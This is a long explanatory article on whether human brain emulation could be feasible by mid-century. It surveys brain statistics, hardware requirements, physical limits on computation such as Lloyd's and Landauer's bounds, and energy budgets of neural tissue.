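# Physical limits of computation and the feasibility of simulating human minds by mid-century

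## What a simulated human mind is and how its feasibility is judged

Simulating a human mind means running a computer model of a human brain that is detailed enough to behave as a person would. Nobody has done it. Neuroscientists have working models of some circuits in worms, fish and flies, and a few groups have run networks with about as many neurons as a human brain, though with simplified neurons and largely guessed wiring. It is not yet known whether future computers could run a detailed model of a human brain, along with the body and surroundings it needs, and if so how fast, with how much energy and how soon. Mid-century here means roughly 2045 to 2055.

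*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, divides emulation into scanning a brain, turning the scan into a software model and running that model on a large enough computer. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes that emulation succeeds and works out the economy of a world with copied minds, or "ems", many of which run far faster than people.

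Philosophers also ask whether such a model would be conscious or would be the same person as the original. The technical literature mostly sets those questions aside, and they don't need to be answered to judge whether the machine would run.

### Simulation, emulation and virtual humans

Sandberg and Bostrom took the word "emulation" from computer science, where an emulator is a program that mimics the low-level workings of another machine. In their usage, a simulation matches a system's outward results, while an emulation also matches the internal causes of those results, at some chosen level of description. Formally, a system has a state x that changes by a rule f, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and its output depends on its state. A second system with rule F simulates the first if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state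 and receives the same inputs. It emulates the first if F and f are the same rule, apart from a relabelling of the states.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model picks up the writer's style and opinions and can produce convincing new entries. But the diary holds far less information than its writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up something plausible, while an emulation would retrieve the stored memory or report that there was none.

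Sandberg and Bostrom themselves point out a problem with the strict definition. Even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so two almost identical brains will diverge, and no model could match a real brain's activity for long. They suggest a softer standard, in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. The model then behaves in a way the original could have, even if the original behaved differently.

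A *whole brain emulation* is a computer model of a particular brain that reproduces its internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. *Brain simulation* is a looser term for any computer model of brain activity. It includes networks of 86 billion model neurons, the size of a human brain, whose wiring is generated from statistics. These networks are not emulations because they don't reproduce a particular brain. Schons (2026), in *Building Brains on a Computer*, argues that a viable emulation needs at least a wiring diagram, some non-neuronal cells and modulatory systems such as hormones, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No existing model has all of these. Schons also expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data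 from many brains. Such a model might think like a human being without having any one person's memories.

A *virtual human* is a simulated human brain together with the simulated body and surroundings it needs. How realistic the body must be is disputed, and Zanichelli and colleagues give arguments on both sides. One argument for a realistic body is that people's motor skills fit the length and mass of their own limbs, hormones alter mood and drives, and brains deprived of sensation or movement develop deficits. The second argument, against needing one, is that people who lose limbs or hear through a cochlear implant keep their memories and identity. The second argument seems stronger if the model's synapses can change, because only then could it adapt to an unfamiliar body as patients do. Brain modellers have begun to adopt physics engines from robotics, which simulate moving bodies and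 their contacts.

### The brain in numbers

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons comes from 2009 data on the brains of four men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, reanalysed the data and found that such a small sample only places the male average between 73 and 99 billion. The only other whole-brain count Goriely could find, on five women aged 71 to 84, puts the average between 61 and 73 billion, and the difference has no clear explanation. Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the standard figure, although Lent's own group made the lower count. The disagreement matters little for feasibility because the extremes differ by a factor of about 1.6 and other uncertainties are far larger.

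About 69 billion of the 86 billion neurons are in the cerebellum, which takes up a tenth of the brain's volume. About 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex, but counts vary there too. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a review of three studies, reports averages from 10 to 21 billion and differences between individuals of 100% or more.

Synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, are harder to count. Zanichelli and colleagues give 10^14 to 10^15 for the whole brain and cite a firmer figure for the neocortex, 164 trillion give or take 17%. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* gives a separate figure of about 100 trillion for the cortex's dendritic spines, the small knobs on which many synapses sit. "Of the order of 10^14" is therefore a fair summary, though local densities cast some doubt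 on it. The model in *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex* assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre. Software found about 150 million in the largest piece of human cortex yet imaged at synaptic resolution, a volume of 1.05 cubic millimetres. That is less than a quarter of the assumed density, though the software may have missed many synapses.

Neurons communicate mainly by brief electrical pulses called spikes. Recordings from human cortex and hippocampus, mostly in patients, often show averages of 0.5 to 4 spikes per second at rest, rising to 10 to 20 or more in some cortical neurons during a task. The sample is small and unrepresentative, and it leaves out the cerebellum, where Purkinje cells in various animals fire 20 to 100 times per second.

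Nerve fibres carry spikes at speeds from under one metre per second to roughly a hundred, depending on the fibre's thickness and insulation. At 10 metres per second, a spike takes about 17 milliseconds to travel the 167-millimetre length of an adult brain, while signals between neighbouring neurons take about a millisecond. A model has to reproduce these delays because many synapses strengthen when the sending neuron fires some tens of milliseconds before the receiving one, and weaken when the order is reversed.

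The brain runs on about 20 watts, and *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* gives an estimate of 15 to 25 watts. It makes up roughly 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025). *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* treats 20 watts as the brain's supply of glucose, and assigns only 0.1 watts of usable cell fuel to computation in the cortex and 3.5 watts to long-distance communication. Comparisons between brains and computers can therefore shift by a factor of a hundred or more depending on which figure the writer uses.

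### What a machine has to supply

The most familiar measure of a computer is its speed in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations (arithmetic on decimal numbers) per second. A brain model also needs enough fast memory to hold the current state of every neuron and synapse. Storing just one 32-bit number for each of 10^14 synapses takes 400 terabytes.

A computer can be fast enough to simulate a brain but have too little memory. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a mouse brain needs around 10^14 FLOP/s and one to two terabytes of memory. A single Blackwell Ultra, a recent AI chip, calculates fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory, which is too little to hold the model.

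Simulating a brain also requires moving data, which can take far more energy than arithmetic. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* notes that adding two 32-bit numbers may take about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take about 64,000 times more. There is also a growing gap between how fast chips calculate and how fast data can reach them, which engineers call the *memory wall*. Spikes must travel between chips too. When researchers at Fudan University ran a simplified network the size of a human brain on about 14,000 graphics processors, it ran up to about 120 times slower than real time, which Schons attributes mainly to processors waiting for messages from one another.

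The *real-time factor* is computing time divided by simulated time, so at a factor of 65, one simulated second takes 65 seconds to compute. Its inverse, the *speed-up*, is how many times faster than a biological brain the model runs. A higher speed-up tightens every other requirement except the amount of memory. At a speed-up of 1,000, a signal that takes 17 milliseconds to cross the brain has to arrive in 17 microseconds, and one that takes a millisecond to travel between neighbours has to arrive in one microsecond. Adding more chips increases total arithmetic and memory but also lengthens the wires, so a warehouse of processors may have enough FLOP/s for a fast mind and still deliver its spikes too late. Even if the spikes arrive on time, the system may use more electricity than anyone will pay for.

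### Levels of detail

The size of each of these requirements depends on how finely the brain is modeled. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract modules of thought down to quantum interactions. Most of the argument concerns three of them.

On the top rung is the *point neuron*, a neuron modelled as a single unit without shape. The simplest common type is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which has one changing quantity, the voltage u across its membrane:

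τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I

Incoming current I raises the voltage u through the resistance R, and the voltage leaks back towards its resting value u_rest at a rate set by τ. When u crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. The model takes little computation to run, but it leaves out the ion channels that shape real spikes and the dendrites, the branching fibres that receive most inputs.

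A *multi-compartment neuron* model divides the cell into connected segments, each with its own voltage and ion channels, so that a dendrite can produce local spikes before the cell body responds. Some models use thousands of segments. Two to five may be enough in many situations, though this judgement is based on the effects known so far and could change.

Below this level, a model can follow chemical concentrations, then proteins, and finally individual molecules atom by atom. Atomic simulations usually cover picoseconds or nanoseconds and at best a few microseconds, whereas ion channels often open and close over milliseconds or longer. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic at present to simulate even one neuron this way for a useful length of time. They expect atomic simulations to supply numbers for coarser models instead.

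Emulating a brain is practical only if the model can leave out the finest physical details. Sandberg and Bostrom call the needed condition *scale separation*, meaning that at some level, finer details affect the larger behaviour only through simple averages. A laser has this property, so physicists can predict its light without tracking each atom, but a turbulent fluid does not. If the brain also lacked it, a model at any practical level would fail as an emulation. In an informal poll at the 2007 workshop, most participants guessed that the right level lies between spiking networks and a model that includes the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Because the level was uncertain, the computing estimates in the 2008 roadmap spanned fifteen orders of magnitude, and Zanichelli and colleagues still regard the matter as unresolved.

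### Four separate questions

People who disagree about simulated minds are often answering different questions. The first is whether physics permits them. Sandberg and Bostrom start from the physical Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a general-purpose computer can compute anything that a physical system computes, but they add that this does not make the computation feasible. The second is whether engineers with enough time and money could build a suitable machine, given the limits of real chips, cables and cooling. The third is whether they could build it by mid-century, which is harder still to answer because it also depends on the pace of progress and on who funds the work.

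Simulating a human mind also requires brain data to load into the computer, and it is uncertain whether anyone would have it. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Schons estimates that a single chip of that decade could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, yet there is still no convincing emulation of the worm. Schons blames missing measurements, because the best recordings capture only about half of the worm's neurons at once, for a few minutes, while it is immobilized.

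The shortage is far worse for humans. The largest piece of human cortex imaged at synaptic resolution is 0.00007% of the brain, and its first release contained 104 fully checked cells out of some 16,000. Uncompressed images of a whole brain at 10-nanometre resolution would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, while the world's total digital storage in 2025 was perhaps 16 zettabytes. Compression and cheaper imaging can reduce that problem, but Zanichelli and colleagues think recording every neuron in a living human brain will never be possible. Modellers would therefore have to infer how each neuron behaves from its structure and chemistry. Work on this has begun in mice, where the size of a synapse predicts its strength.

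If physical limits ruled out simulating a human mind, the question of feasibility would be settled, but showing that they allow it would leave most of the question open. Even if a large enough computer exists in 2050, the best model available to run on it might be a brain-sized network whose connections are generated from statistics rather than copied from a particular person's brain.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

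Physical laws set limits on computation that hold for every design at any date. They can rule out a given speed or level of energy use, but a limit far above the brain's needs leaves open whether anyone can build a machine that comes close to it. Counting estimates multiply neurons, synapses and firing rates by the work each event requires. They indicate how much computation a simulation would need at each level of detail, but not which level is necessary. Only experiments on neurons and small brains provide evidence about that, by testing where a simpler model stops matching the tissue, and results from a worm or a patch of mouse cortex may not apply to a person.

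Measured runs on supercomputers and *neuromorphic hardware* include factors that estimates on paper tend to miss, especially the time spent moving data. Neuromorphic chips keep memory beside processing and compute mainly when spikes arrive. If the simulated wiring is invented, however, a run tests the machine but hardly tests the model. Hardware trends can be used to estimate when a measured shortfall will close, if the trends hold. Arithmetic, memory and the links between chips need separate projections because they have improved at different rates.

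Expert forecasts are the only evidence that covers all the requirements at once, including the brain data that hardware trends leave out, but they are also the weakest evidence. Schons guesses that the first human emulation will come in the late 2040s if emulations of smaller brains succeed first, with error bars that add another 20 to 50 years.

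## Physical bounds on speed and memory

A computer's energy limits how many steps it can take per second, and its energy and size together limit how many bits it can store, whatever it is made of. Physicists have calculated both limits, which are so high that we can infer little about real machines from them.

### Energy and speed

A computer works by changing state, and each new state has to be distinguishable from the last. In quantum mechanics, two states can be told apart with certainty only if they are *orthogonal*, meaning that a system in one of them has no chance of turning up in the other when someone measures it. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E, counted from its lowest possible energy, needs at least this long to reach an orthogonal state:

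t = h/4E

Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Written as a rate, the same limit is 2E/πħ steps per second, where ħ is h/2π. This is about 6 × 10^33 steps per second for each joule.

The proof is short. Any quantum state is a sum of components with definite energies E_n, and each component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy, so a state with little energy changes slowly. The overlap between the starting state and the state at time t is

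S(t) = Σ |c_n|² e^(−iE_n t/ħ)

where |c_n|² is the weight of each component. When the two states are orthogonal, S(t) is zero, so its real and imaginary parts both vanish. Margolus and Levitin apply the inequality cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x), which holds for every x from zero up, to the real part. Setting S(t) to zero then leaves 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, so t cannot be less than h/4E.

An older bound on speed used the spread of a system's energy instead of the average. A system can have a large spread and a modest average, so this bound left open whether a computer with little energy could run arbitrarily fast. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, combined it with the bound based on average energy and showed that some states come arbitrarily close to the combined limit.

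The figure of 6 × 10^33 applies to a system that flips back and forth between two states. A long computation passes through many different states, and its maximum rate is half as high, about 3 × 10^33 per second per joule. Dividing the same energy among more processors doesn't raise the total rate. If N logic gates share the energy equally, each gets 1/N of it and runs at 1/N of the speed.

### Lloyd's "ultimate laptop"

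Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* contains the best-known application of the theorem, to a hypothetical computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all of its mass were available as energy, E = mc² would give it 9 × 10^16 joules. Multiplying this by the theorem's limit of 6 × 10^33 operations per second per joule gives 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Lloyd calculated the memory from entropy, which measures how many microscopic states a system could be in. A system with W possible states can store log₂ W bits. Counting the states of a kilogram of matter and energy exactly would require a full theory of particles and gravity, which nobody has, so Lloyd treated the litre as a box of light with the same total energy. The light would have a temperature of about 590 million kelvin, and its entropy corresponds to 2.1 × 10^31 bits. This leaves out other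 kinds of particle, but even 10,000 times as many kinds would raise the answer only tenfold.

Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar speed limit in 1962. Its usual form is mc²/h, or about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram, exactly a quarter of Lloyd's figure. Bremermann derived it from the energy needed to communicate a bit, but Lloyd notes that critics said the argument misread the uncertainty relation between energy and time. The Margolus–Levitin theorem provides a firmer basis for a limit of about the same size.

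The *Bekenstein bound* limits the memory of a region of radius R containing energy E to at most 2πER/(ħc ln 2) bits. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, expresses this as 2.6 × 10^43 bits per kilogram per metre of radius. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the bound is about 1.6 × 10^42 bits. This is nearly eleven orders of magnitude above Lloyd's estimate, so Lloyd's is the tighter limit for a machine of that size.

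Only a black hole reaches the Bekenstein bound. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, for which the formula gives 3.8 × 10^16 bits. Lloyd calculates the same figure from the entropy of black holes. Compressing the one-litre laptop, which holds about 10^31 bits, into a black hole would therefore remove most of its memory but leave its total speed unchanged. The two cases are easy to confuse. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives the memory of a one-kilogram "ultimate laptop" as 10^17 bits, which is roughly the capacity of the black hole rather than the one-litre laptop.

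### How far a brain model falls below the bounds

Lloyd also considers a kilogram that remains ordinary matter, which contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each nucleus stored one bit, and the electrical forces between particles carried out the logic, each bit could change about 10^15 times per second, for a total of 10^40 operations per second. Sandberg gives the same maximum switching rate for molecular machines, because faster switching would involve more energy than chemical bonds can withstand.

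The table compares both figures with three illustrative demands for simulating a brain in real time.

| Demand (operations per second) | Orders of magnitude below Lloyd's laptop (5.4 × 10^50) | Orders of magnitude below a kilogram of ordinary matter (10^40) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 32.7 | 22 |
| 10^22 | 28.7 | 18 |
| 10^25 | 25.7 | 15 |

The comparison somewhat overstates the machines' capacity, because Lloyd's operations are elementary logic steps and multiplying two decimal numbers takes thousands of them. If the demands are in FLOP/s, each gap shrinks by three or four orders of magnitude but is still at least eleven orders of magnitude.

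Memory isn't a problem either. Storing one number per synapse takes 400 terabytes, or 3.2 × 10^15 bits, which a third of a microgram of matter could hold at one bit per atom. Even the one-kilogram black hole could hold the data for about twelve such brains. *The Search for Technosignatures* cites a minimum of 10^-16 watts to transmit a billion bits per second. That data rate is about ten times what a person's senses take in, according to the estimate in *Are you living in a computer simulation?* (Bostrom, 2003).

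No known law of physics forbids a computer from running a human brain model at any of these levels of demand. The bounds would start to matter if the model had to track every atom. A brain has roughly 10^26 atoms, and molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds). Running in real time would take some 10^41 atom updates per second, each needing many operations. That is more than Lloyd's kilogram of ordinary matter could perform, so the computer would have to be much heavier than the brain it simulated.

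These margins are so large that the speed bound is little guide to what a working computer needs. By Lloyd's formula, the mass of a single carbon atom would be enough for 10^25 operations per second, but a carbon atom could not run a mind because it could not hold the data.

### Disputes and refinements

Sandberg introduces the subject of speed by quoting the physicist Rolf Landauer on people who scribble E = h/t and call it a fundamental limit: "The trouble begins when people publish their napkins." Jordan (2017) makes a more technical version of that complaint in *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy*. The Margolus–Levitin theorem limits how fast a system can pass through orthogonal states, and Lloyd assumes that every logic operation needs a new one. Jordan describes a quantum computer for which this assumption fails.

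In Jordan's design, some of the quantum bits act as a clock that records how far the program has got. The machine starts in a superposition of many clock readings, about as many as the program has steps. This broad wave then travels along the clock, passing through only about three orthogonal states however long the program is. Running the whole program therefore takes about as long as the theorem requires for flipping a single bit. Idle steps added at both ends of the program ensure that no real work has been done at the start and that the answer is probably complete at the end, with a probability of at least 88% in Jordan's worked example.

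In this design, the ratio of speed to energy grows without limit as the program gets longer. Jordan concludes that energy alone doesn't limit computing speed, and that a real limit also needs assumptions about how densely matter can store information and how fast signals can travel. The design suggests why density matters, because its clock uses about one quantum bit per step, so a longer program needs a larger machine. Jordan's objection seems correct, and it means that Lloyd's figure is not a proven limit. The objection is no evidence that simulating minds is impossible, since removing a limit on speed could only make it more feasible.

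Work from 2025 and 2026 has mostly restated the bounds or applied them to new cases. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) restates them in terms of free energy, the part of a system's energy that can do useful work, and finds that exactly half of a black hole's energy is available for computing. This changes the black-hole case by a factor of two, which is negligible compared with the gaps in the table. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) treats the Bekenstein bound as a limit on how densely a computer can pack memory, which doesn't affect human-scale machines.

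*Natural Intelligence* (2025) applies the bounds to living things and finds that they process vastly more information than computers do. This comparison includes the information processing involved in harvesting energy, metabolism and reproduction. A brain model can leave out most of that if coarser descriptions capture how the brain behaves.

### Why no machine will come close

To use all its mass as energy, Lloyd's ultimate laptop would have to become a plasma at around a billion degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. In a real computer, nearly all the energy stays in the mass of its particles and does no computing. Real computers also use enormous numbers of electrons to represent each bit, which wastes capacity but makes them reliable and possible to manufacture.

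Errors would be another difficulty, because a computer that corrects them has to discard the unwanted information as heat. Lloyd calculates that at 10^50 operations per second, the glowing laptop would overheat unless fewer than one operation in ten billion went wrong, because it could radiate this information only so fast through its surface. Even at that error rate, about 4 × 10^26 watts, roughly the Sun's output, would have to flow through the laptop. It would use up the energy equivalent of its entire mass in less than a nanosecond.

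The version made of ordinary matter avoids the explosion, but is still limited by data transfer and cooling. Lloyd points out that reading or writing 10^23 bits one after another, at 10^12 bits per second, would take thousands of years, so such a memory would need a huge number of parallel connections. *Reversible computing & MBrains* (Bradbury, 1999), a message to an online mailing list, quotes a calculation by the engineer Eric Drexler for computers built from molecule-sized mechanical parts. At a billion cycles per second, their logic would give off 10^12 watts per cubic metre, more than any cooling system could remove from a large block.

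A solid sphere's heat production grows with its volume, but the surface that radiates the heat away grows more slowly. Sandberg's formula gives the largest safe radius as 3σT⁴/P, where T is the highest temperature the material can stand, P is the heat produced per cubic metre and σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to radiated heat. At 1,000 kelvin and 10^12 watts per cubic metre, the radius is less than a fifth of a micrometre. Pumped coolant would allow larger blocks, but it takes up space and needs power.

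Many fundamental limits on computation are so loose that engineering limits stop designers long before physics does, as Igor Markov argued in a 2014 *Nature* review, *Limits on fundamental limits to computation*. The review distinguishes loose limits from tight ones across manufacturing, energy, space, design effort and algorithms, and shows that engineers have found ways around some limits that once looked firm. Lloyd's bound is extremely loose. It doesn't indicate how to build a machine or what one would cost, and it can't be used to predict when one will be built. Lloyd calculated that computers would need another 250 years of steady exponential progress to reach the bound, but thought it highly unlikely that progress would continue for so long.

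### Bostrom's planet-sized computer

The most famous use of such large numbers for simulated minds is Bostrom's simulation argument, which concerns whether people might already be living in a simulation. Bostrom cites Lloyd's bound but relies on a more cautious figure from an unpublished manuscript by Robert Bradbury, 10^42 operations per second for a computer with about the mass of a large planet. Bostrom then estimates how many operations it would take to simulate every human life in history, and concludes that the computer could do it with less than a millionth of its processing power for one second.

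There would be more than enough matter for such a machine. Bostrom cites a design by Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, excluding cooling and power supply, that would perform 10^21 instructions per second. Reaching 10^42 would take 10^21 of these cubes, or about a millionth of the Earth's volume.

Heat is a much bigger obstacle. A solid ball the size of Jupiter with a surface at 1,000 kelvin radiates about 3.5 × 10^21 watts. At 10^42 operations per second, that is 3.5 × 10^-21 joules per operation, about a third of the minimum heat released by erasing one bit at that temperature. The ball would therefore melt unless it erased bits very rarely.

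Bradbury (1999), in *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, rejected solid Jupiter-sized computers because they would melt if they used a star's full power. He proposed thin shells nested around a star instead, each running on the waste heat of the shell inside it. At Bostrom's 10^42 operations per second, such a machine using the Sun's whole output would have about 4 × 10^-16 joules for each operation, over 100,000 times more than the solid ball. Bostrom's figure is therefore believable for a computer with the mass of a planet if it is spread over a region far larger than a planet.

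Bostrom makes a small arithmetic error in estimating the number of operations needed to simulate human history. He multiplies 100 billion people by 50 years each, 30 million seconds per year and 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, and gives the result as 10^33 to 10^36 operations. The product is about 10^34 to 10^37. At the upper end, the machine would need fifteen millionths of its power for one second instead of one millionth, which doesn't affect the argument.

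A more serious uncertainty is how much computation each brain needs. Bostrom's range assumes that a model can leave out the inner workings of synapses and dendrites, though he concedes that more detail might be necessary. At 10^25 operations per second per brain, simulating the whole of history would take about 1.5 × 10^45 operations, or 25 minutes of the machine's time. Bostrom argues that the surroundings would add little, because the program would fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looked. These totals count only operations. The simulation could take longer to run, because each moment of a simulated life depends on the one before and signals take time to cross the machine.

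Bostrom's conclusion that such a computer could simulate an enormous number of minds therefore holds even if the inputs contain large errors. But it has little bearing on what will be possible in 2050, because Bostrom makes no assumption about when the computer might be built. The simulation argument works equally well if building it takes humanity hundreds of thousands of years.

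## The energy cost of computation and how far it can fall

The limits on speed and memory leave plenty of room for a brain simulation, but they don't set a minimum for the electricity it turns into heat. Physics sets such a minimum only for erasing information. That minimum is tiny, and a computer that avoids erasing information can in principle go below it.

### The Landauer limit

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived the minimum in 1961. Suppose a memory cell holds 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has two possible states, so its entropy is k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. Resetting the cell to 0, whatever it held before, leaves one possible state and an entropy of zero. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let total entropy fall on average, so the surroundings have to gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain entropy by absorbing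 heat, at a rate of Q/T for an amount of heat Q. The reset therefore releases at least

Q = kT ln 2

This is the *Landauer limit*. It is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules at 300 kelvin (about room temperature) and 3.0 × 10^-21 joules at 310 kelvin (human body temperature).

The limit applies whenever an operation merges distinct states. Overwriting an unknown bit does this, because the old value is lost. An AND gate does too, because it outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. If all four pairs are equally likely, the gate takes in two bits of information and returns about 0.8, losing about 1.2 bits. A NOT gate loses nothing, because its input can always be worked out from its output, and the limit sets no minimum energy for it or for any other computation that loses no information.

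### Laboratory tests

Philosophers and physicists disputed the limit for decades, partly because the heat from erasing one bit is so hard to measure. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, measured it using a silica bead two micrometres wide, suspended in water. A laser beam switching between two points 10,000 times per second created two neighbouring wells where the bead could rest, with the left well representing 0 and the right representing 1.

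To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the wells from more than 8 kT to 2.2 kT, moved the water past the laser so that drag pushed the bead to the chosen side, and then raised the barrier again. A camera recorded the bead's position 502 times per second, and the team calculated the heat from its path, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles. In some cycles random thermal motion moved the bead, and the heat was below the limit or even negative, but the average heat did not fall below the limit. When the team pushed the bead more slowly, over as long as 40 seconds, the average levelled off at about kT ln 2.

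*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015), a longer account of the experiment, gives a fitted minimum of 0.72 kT, close to the theoretical 0.693 kT, with an error of 0.15 kT on each measurement. That agreement depends on two approximations. The team averaged only the cycles in which the bead ended up in the intended well, and they counted only the heat from the push. Simulations suggested that the heat they left out was about a tenth of the limit. The experiment is good evidence that heat falls to roughly kT ln 2 and levels off there, but it can't determine the value to two decimal places.

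Other groups have since reached the limit with quite different kinds of memory. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) reports that erasing bits stored in tiny magnetic islands gave off heat within two standard deviations of the limit. These islands are closer to a practical storage device than a bead in water is. The experiment in *Feedback traps for virtual potentials* (2016) measured both the work put in and the heat given off, while earlier tests had measured only one of them. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) describes a test on a single atom.

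Some results appear to break the limit. *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath* (Dago and Bellon, 2026) describes a memory made from a tiny vibrating beam, with a feedback circuit that switches an electric force to create the two wells. When the circuit switched slightly late, each crossing between wells drew energy out of the beam and cooled it, and erasing a bit took only 78% of the limit. When it switched early, erasure took about 130%. Dago and Bellon don't regard the 78% result as a violation, because the circuit has to store which well the beam came from, and clearing that record also takes energy. If the delay were very long, the measured work would fall to zero, and clearing the record would take exactly kT ln 2.

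Shimizu, Chida and colleagues (2025) at the Japanese company NTT tested a silicon cell of the type used in computer memory, which stores a bit as charge on a capacitor, in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells*. Their device could count the electrons one at a time. Even with effectively unlimited time, the cell never reached the Landauer limit, and it released more heat when they required fewer errors. By their formula, each erasure releases about 4.3 kT of heat, six times the limit, when the two states are 3.7 electrons on either side of the midpoint.

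Unlike the bead and the beam, which have two wells and can hold a 0 or a 1 at rest, a capacitor has only one resting charge for a given voltage. When the voltage returns to neutral, the stored charge is out of equilibrium, and its energy turns to heat as it drains away. Extending the same formula to one error in 10^15 gives roughly 30 kT, more than 40 times the Landauer limit. Shimizu and colleagues expect the constraint to apply widely, since most circuits consist of transistors and capacitors. If they are right, the minimum energy use of ordinary electronics is well above kT ln 2, though still far below what today's chips use.

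### Why fast erasure costs more

All these experiments approached the limit only when they went slowly. The reason is friction. Moving a bead through water requires a force proportional to its speed, and the energy lost is force times distance. Doing the same job in half the time therefore doubles the loss. In Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, the minimum work W for a memory dominated by friction lies in this range:

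ln 2 + Var(x)/(2Dτ) ≤ W/kT ≤ ln 2 + 2 Var(x)/(Dτ)

Here τ is the time allowed, Var(x) measures how far apart the two states are, and D is the diffusion coefficient, which is high when friction is low. The two ends differ by a factor of four because a fast procedure only has to push the bead just over the midpoint, which is half the distance, and the bead then settles by itself. Proesmans and colleagues calculate that the excess work in three earlier experiments was about three to six times the minimum possible.

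The extra energy needed for faster erasure depends heavily on the device. For the bead, the excess was about 8 kT divided by the duration in seconds. Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026), in *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, used a beam that vibrates 1,090 times per second in air, with much less friction. Its excess was about 0.004 kT divided by the duration in seconds, about 2,000 times smaller than the bead's.

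Barros and colleagues also trained a neural network to find better ways of moving the wells. When they erased a bit within a single vibration, which is less time than the beam needs to settle, the learned procedure used a quarter of the work of the simple one and rarely failed. At such speeds the beam has no time to shed heat, so it warms up. In the ideal case its temperature doubles, and the minimum work rises from 0.69 kT to 1 kT before counting friction. Faster erasure therefore always takes more energy, but better devices and control can make the increase much smaller.

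### What 20 watts could pay for

At the Landauer limit for 310 kelvin, the brain's 20 watts would be enough to erase about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. This is an upper bound on the brain's rate of erasure, reached only if all of its power went into erasing bits with the least possible energy. It is not a measure of the brain's computing power, though writers sometimes treat such figures as one.

The Landauer limit allows the brain about 70 million bit erasures per synapse per second, assuming 10^14 synapses. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gives 20 million, dividing a somewhat higher total among more synapses. A typical synapse receives perhaps one spike per second, and nobody has evidence that it erases millions of bits in response. At that rate, the brain uses about 2 × 10^-13 joules for each arriving spike, some 70 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit.

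Using the energy of real biological events gives a much lower figure. *Energetics of the brain and AI* recounts a 1989 calculation by the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who divided an assumed 10 watts of usable power by the 5 × 10^-15 joules a signal needs to jump between two neighbouring gaps in a nerve fibre's insulation. This gives 2 × 10^15 jumps per second, about three million times below the Landauer ceiling. Even this figure counts signals rather than computation, since a jump only moves information along the fibre.

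The ceiling is also not an upper bound on computation, because steps that erase nothing don't count towards it. It also doesn't indicate how much computation a computer would need to imitate the brain. A digital model may need thousands of arithmetic steps to simulate what an ion channel does by opening.

### Where the brain's energy goes

The best-known energy budgets for brain tissue are calculated from measurements, since nobody can meter each process separately. David Attwell and Simon Laughlin worked out how many ions cross a neuron's membrane during each kind of activity, and how much energy the neuron needs to pump them back. Their budget for rodent grey matter, *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), assigns 47% of signalling energy to spikes, 34% to the effects of the neurotransmitter glutamate on receiving cells, and 13% to keeping neurons at their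 resting voltage.

Attwell and Laughlin's figure for spikes was too high because they assumed that a spike lets in four times as much sodium as it needs, a ratio measured in the giant nerve fibre of the squid. Later recordings from mammalian cortex put the ratio at 1.24. With that correction, *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) cut the share for spikes in the cortex to 21% and raised the share for receiving cells to 50%. In the cerebellum, which contains most of the brain's neurons, 54% goes to maintaining resting voltages.

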